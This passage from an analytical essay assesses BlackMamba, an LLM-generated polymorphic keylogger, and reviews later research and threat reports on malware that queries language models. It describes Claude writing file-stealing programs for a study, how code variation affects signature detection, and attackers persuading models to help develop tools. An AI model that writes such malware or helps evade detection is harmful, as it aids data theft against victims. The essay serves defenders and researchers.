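Field Effect said that even basic products would detect or block BlackMamba's actions "in a truly operational case", which comes close to claiming that EDR always catches malware like this. One miss is enough to refute that claim, so the dispute depends largely on whether HYAS's test resembled real use. If HYAS used a fully licensed, updated product with a typical customer's settings, and an analyst who checked the server also found nothing, then Field Effect was wrong about at least one leading product. If HYAS used a trial version that nobody monitored, its result is weak evidence of how well companies are actually protected. HYAS could have settled this by publishing the details of its test.

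Sims's own advice to defenders was fairly close to the critics'. In the interview that VPNMentora reposted, he said that the best defence was for companies to have their "human hunt teams" look out for this kind of activity while developers improved the automated controls. Hunt teams search a company's records for attacks that its software has missed. His advice implies that people could find BlackMamba and that software would eventually detect it too, which is a much weaker claim than "virtually undetectable". Holland also thought that the most discreet malware required skilled human hunters, so the two men disagreed mainly about whether BlackMamba was that discreet.

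### Commercial interests

The companies in this dispute all sold security products or services, and their advice tended to favour their own. HYAS, which sold protective DNS, argued that EDR was not enough. SentinelOne, which sold EDR, said that a good EDR product was enough to catch code in memory, and ended its post by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Blystone recommended monitoring outgoing connections and pointed out that Intrusion's product recorded them. Field Effect sold a service in which its analysts monitored customers' systems, and stressed that software needed analysts. IBM, too, sold simulated attacks and threat detection.

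SentinelOne was also a HYAS customer. HYAS published a case study about SentinelOne's use of HYAS Protect and marketed the product as an addition to SentinelOne's Singularity platform, the same product line that stopped the keylogger in the video. HYAS thus had a reason to argue that EDR needed a supplement, but no reason to argue that it was worthless.

The critics did not always agree with one another. Holland wrote the November 2024 post because SentinelOne's chief executive had suggested in an interview that security software shouldn't need constant updates. Field Effect called this kind of talk sensational and harmful to the industry. It had made a similar complaint about the coverage of BlackMamba the year before.

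## Later evidence: measured code variation and malware found in circulation

In 2023, neither HYAS nor its critics measured how much a model's malicious code changes from one request to the next. Hortea and colleagues measured this in May 2026, using a far more capable model than any available to Sims. By then, security companies had also begun to find malware that queried a language model while running, which made it possible to compare the 2023 predictions with real cases.

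### One task, two hundred programs

Hortea's team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write programs that steal files. Each program had one part to find the files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server, and one to join the other three. For the first 100 programs, the team described only what each part should do. For another 100, they also told the model to make each version different and showed it a record of earlier versions.

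Only working code counted, since broken code can look extremely varied. Claude wrote tests for the first three parts, and code that failed them went back for correction. A conventional script then ran the complete program in an isolated environment, decrypted the data that reached a dummy server and compared it with the original files.

To measure variation, the team converted each piece of code into a tree representing its grammatical structure. They counted the fewest additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tree into another, then divided that number by the size of the larger tree to get a distance. A distance of 0 means two versions have the same structure, and 0.38 means the number of changes equals 38% of the elements in the larger tree.

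The model's code varied noticeably even when nobody asked for variety. The average distance between two versions was 0.35 for finding files, 0.38 for encryption and 0.24 for sending, but only 0.085 for the joining script. Asking for variety raised the first three averages slightly, to 0.38, 0.43 and 0.26, and raised the joining script's average much more, to 0.38.

The programs written without that demand are the better comparison for BlackMamba, which sent the same request every time. They varied more in structure than in method. Sixty of the file-finding routines went through folders one way and forty another, but all 100 got the list of files from the operating system in the same way. All 100 sending routines used the same network protocol and encoding. This fits Field Effect's argument that rewriting a program leaves its techniques recognisable, although the experiment involved file theft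 rather than keylogging.

When told to vary its code, the model also changed some of the techniques. Every encryption routine had a different design, and about a third of the sending routines switched to another network protocol. Field Effect's dismissal of such variations is therefore less convincing when an attacker specifically asks for new techniques.

### Why a few signatures were enough

The team next looked for signatures, in the form of sequences of up to ten code elements. One rule caught all 100 versions of the sending routine, and one rule caught all 100 joining scripts, with or without the demand for variety. The other two parts needed three rules at most. (The paper's abstract mentions only the single rule, which overstates the result for those two parts.)

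This small number of rules was enough because the parts had to work together. The joining script had to find each other part by a known name and pass it information in an agreed order. The model could rewrite everything inside a part, but it did not change these connections. Hortea and colleagues call the variation "wide but shallow".

But the team's own instructions had fixed the names and connections, so the experiment partly created the patterns that the signatures matched. The team warns that detection could be harder if a model were asked for one self-contained program, which would have no such connections to preserve. BlackMamba's payload was a single short routine, so the result may not apply to it.

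The team also chose its rules after seeing all 100 versions, whereas a defender usually has to write a rule from the first few and hope it catches the rest. To limit false alarms, the team ignored sequences containing only the programming language's standard vocabulary. Testing the rules on a large set of harmless programs would have been more convincing.

The variation caused more trouble for software that groups similar files, which analysts use so they can study only a few from each family. For three of the four parts of the deliberately varied programs, 88% to 93% of the versions were too unusual in structure to fit any group. A machine-learning model that compared what the code meant put all the versions of each of three parts into a single group. Hortea and colleagues consider this a problem because the model could not tell the variants apart. The grouping could also help defenders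 recognize that 100 different-looking files do the same job, but only if the model could also separate them from harmless files, which this experiment did not address.

The study covered only static detection, which relies on the code alone. The team did not run the programs against an EDR product, so the results cannot show whether behavioural detection would have caught them. In the study's scenario, the attacker also tested each program before using it, whereas BlackMamba ran whatever code it received.

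### Cost and reliability

A working program cost $0.41 in API fees, or $0.73 with the demand for variety. Without the discount for text that the team sent repeatedly, the costs were $0.44 and $1.16. The estimates appear to cover only requests to write code, not to test it. Even if testing doubled the cost, an attacker could afford a unique program for every victim.

Reliability had also improved. Seventy-nine of the 100 ordinary programs and 63 of the 100 deliberately varied ones needed no extra requests. BlackMamba requested simpler code than a four-part program, so a model of this quality would probably have prevented many failed runs. Testing the code beforehand would still be safer for an attacker, but it would leave a finished file for scanners to examine.

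### Models small enough to travel with the malware

Claude runs on remote servers, as did the model behind BlackMamba. Malware that carried its own model would not need an account or a connection, so Hortea and colleagues also tested seven openly available models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They asked these models only for the file-finding part.

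The five smallest models never produced working code, and the next largest succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The largest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%. By the team's measure, its code was even more varied than Claude's, but the variety came from mistakes such as stray text and calls to nonexistent functions.

Five months later, the team got far better results from the same model. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) set out each task as an algorithm and added worked examples. The model then scored 100% on listing files in two programming languages. On writing a backdoor, it scored 100% in one language and 99.2% in the other.

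These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 5.1%, because they count a success whenever at least one of five attempts works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. On that measure, 5.1% becomes about 23%, and a 60% success rate on single attempts becomes 99%. The improvement is still large, and it came from changing the instructions rather than the model.

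Hortea and colleagues nonetheless consider such models too demanding for widespread use in malware. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compression can reduce this, but the malware would still be unusually large and need a lot of the victim's memory and processing power. It would also have to carry the detailed instructions, which would give a scanner something constant to look for.

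### Malware that queries a model

SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research group, reported in September 2025 that it had found MalTerminal, a program that prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that would give an attacker remote control of a machine. MalTerminal relied on an OpenAI interface that the company retired in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it within eight months of BlackMamba's publication. SentinelLABS had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

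Other cases followed, and the model's job differed a good deal from one to the next:

| Malware | What the model supplies | Does the model rewrite the code? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | A keylogging routine | Yes, on every run | Proof of concept |
| MalTerminal | Ransomware or remote-control code | Yes, on request | No known use |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware itself | Planned, but the author had disabled self-updating | Experimental |
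| PROMPTSTEAL (LameHug) | Commands that collect information and documents | Only the commands | Used by APT28 against Ukraine |
| PromptLock | Scripts that search for, steal and encrypt files | Yes, while running | Research prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts another program | Yes, while running | Probably a proof of concept |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A decision about what to do next | No | No confirmed use |

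PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of real use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it against Ukraine in June 2025. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator while it secretly requested Windows commands from a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for openly available models. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to a server the attackers controlled.

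The model's contribution was modest, since a programmer could have written the commands in advance. The commands also did things that a behavioural tool can observe, such as gathering details about the computer and copying documents into one folder. Google gave no figures on how often security software detected the program.

PROMPTFLUX was closer to a classic metamorphic virus than BlackMamba was, because it was meant to rewrite itself. One version was designed to have Google's Gemini model replace its entire source code every hour. Each replacement had to contain the same API key and decoy program, along with instructions for the next rewrite. The developer had disabled the self-update function in the samples Google examined first. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

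The closest successor to BlackMamba is HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group described in the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. HONESTCUE requests source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory. But that code only downloads and starts another malicious program, which the model did not write. Google suspected that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. It also noted that the request stored in the malware was unlikely to look malicious without its context, which makes such misuse harder for a model provider to recognise.

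A malware sample alone is poor evidence of an attack, as PromptLock shows. The security company ESET at first took it for an active threat, but NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that the university's researchers had built it as a proof of concept.

The same caution applies to CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco's security research group Talos described in September 2026. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that the program queries up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and takes whichever action receives the most votes. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Talos linked its developer to posts on criminal forums but could not confirm any use in attacks. The publicly distributed copy contained placeholder keys, so Talos worked out the voting system from the code and did not see the complete program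 run.

CLOSEDQUORUM resembles EyeSpy more than BlackMamba. Its models choose from a limited set of actions and do not write new code, so they replace the attacker who would normally send orders. VOLTA, which Cisco Talos described in October 2026, uses language models for a different kind of judgment. After it steals passwords and wallets, the models profile the victims and rank their most valuable assets.

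### Keys, instructions and the remote API

Malware that queries a remote model normally has to carry instructions for the model and an API key, which identifies the account making the request. SentinelLABS found MalTerminal by searching a large collection of files for text in the format of API keys and text that looked like instructions to a model. Its researchers could then examine the matches for signs of malicious intent. This method works even if the model writes different code every time.

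Talos has since automated a similar search. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a tool that searches existing records about files for keys, instructions and the addresses of AI services, without downloading or running the files. CLOSEDQUORUM was the first discovery Talos published from it. Because many legitimate programs also contain the address of an AI service, the tool looks for combinations, such as an AI service together with a known C2 method. Such searches work best on malware whose author left this text readable, so careless authors may be overrepresented in the known cases.

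Once the malware is discovered, the provider can also cancel its API key, cutting off from the model every copy that uses it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

Later malware depends less on any one account. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, so the attackers could replace a cancelled key by stealing another. CLOSEDQUORUM can continue if one of its four services fails, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' passwords and keys, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group had observed QUIETVAULT in real operations by November 2025.

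PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, can receive new Gemini keys after installation. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that the backdoor's developers had anticipated defenders' countermeasures. But the new keys arrive through a C2 channel, the component HYAS had removed. The other solutions also have drawbacks. Using four services creates four sets of connections that a defender could notice, and QUIETVAULT's AI search works only where the victim has installed suitable tools.

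### The predictions of 2023

HYAS was right that attackers would try malware of this kind, and Google first observed it in live use a little over two years after BlackMamba. HYAS was partly right that trusted services could replace an attacker's own servers. CLOSEDQUORUM does not need a dedicated server for commands, but PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTSPY both use attacker-controlled servers.

Later evidence gives less support to the claim that such malware would be "virtually undetectable". Researchers found these programs, in some cases because of the text that the programs needed to contact a model. However, finding a file in a collection is easier than stopping it on a victim's computer. The reports do not include tests against a range of EDR products, so they do not show what a typical product would have done about BlackMamba.

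Later evidence supports the critics' view that the techniques were familiar. As of February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI-enabled malware. The timing also fits Mühr's expectation that malware authors would adopt AI once ordinary software had done so, although a few mostly experimental programs are weak evidence for a general rule. Henson's argument that a model's code would be less complex than a person's looks weaker now that Claude has written 100 different working encryption routines for less than a dollar each.

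Attackers have made faster progress with AI on their own computers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis of records left behind by attackers, found that they used models to develop tools and look for vulnerabilities. Most persuaded the models to help without sophisticated tricks, and skilled attackers achieved much more than novices. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move towards frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one framework exploited flaws for which fixes already existed, without human input. Attackers who work this way don't need to put a key or a prompt on the victim's machine, so a search like CAIRN's may find nothing. Defenders would then have to rely on older methods of recognising the code or what it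 does.
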